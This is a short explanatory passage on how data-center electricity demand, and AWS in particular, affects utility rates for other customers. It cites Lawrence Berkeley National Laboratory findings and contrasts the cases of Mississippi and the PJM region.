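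Data centers are good customers in one respect, because they keep using power at night, when equipment would otherwise sit partly idle. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, states with faster growth in electricity demand tended to have smaller price increases. But much of that growth came when utilities still had spare capacity, and new plants and equipment have since become more expensive.

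AWS can lower other customers' rates today only if it pays at least the full cost of whatever utilities build for it, and keeps paying even if it uses less power than planned. Regulators also have to update rates to pass the surplus on to those customers. Lower rates are most likely where a utility has spare capacity, or has to replace old plants anyway, as in Mississippi. In PJM, households could benefit from AWS's payments to their local utility and still pay more overall, because the utility's rates don't control the regional price of capacity.
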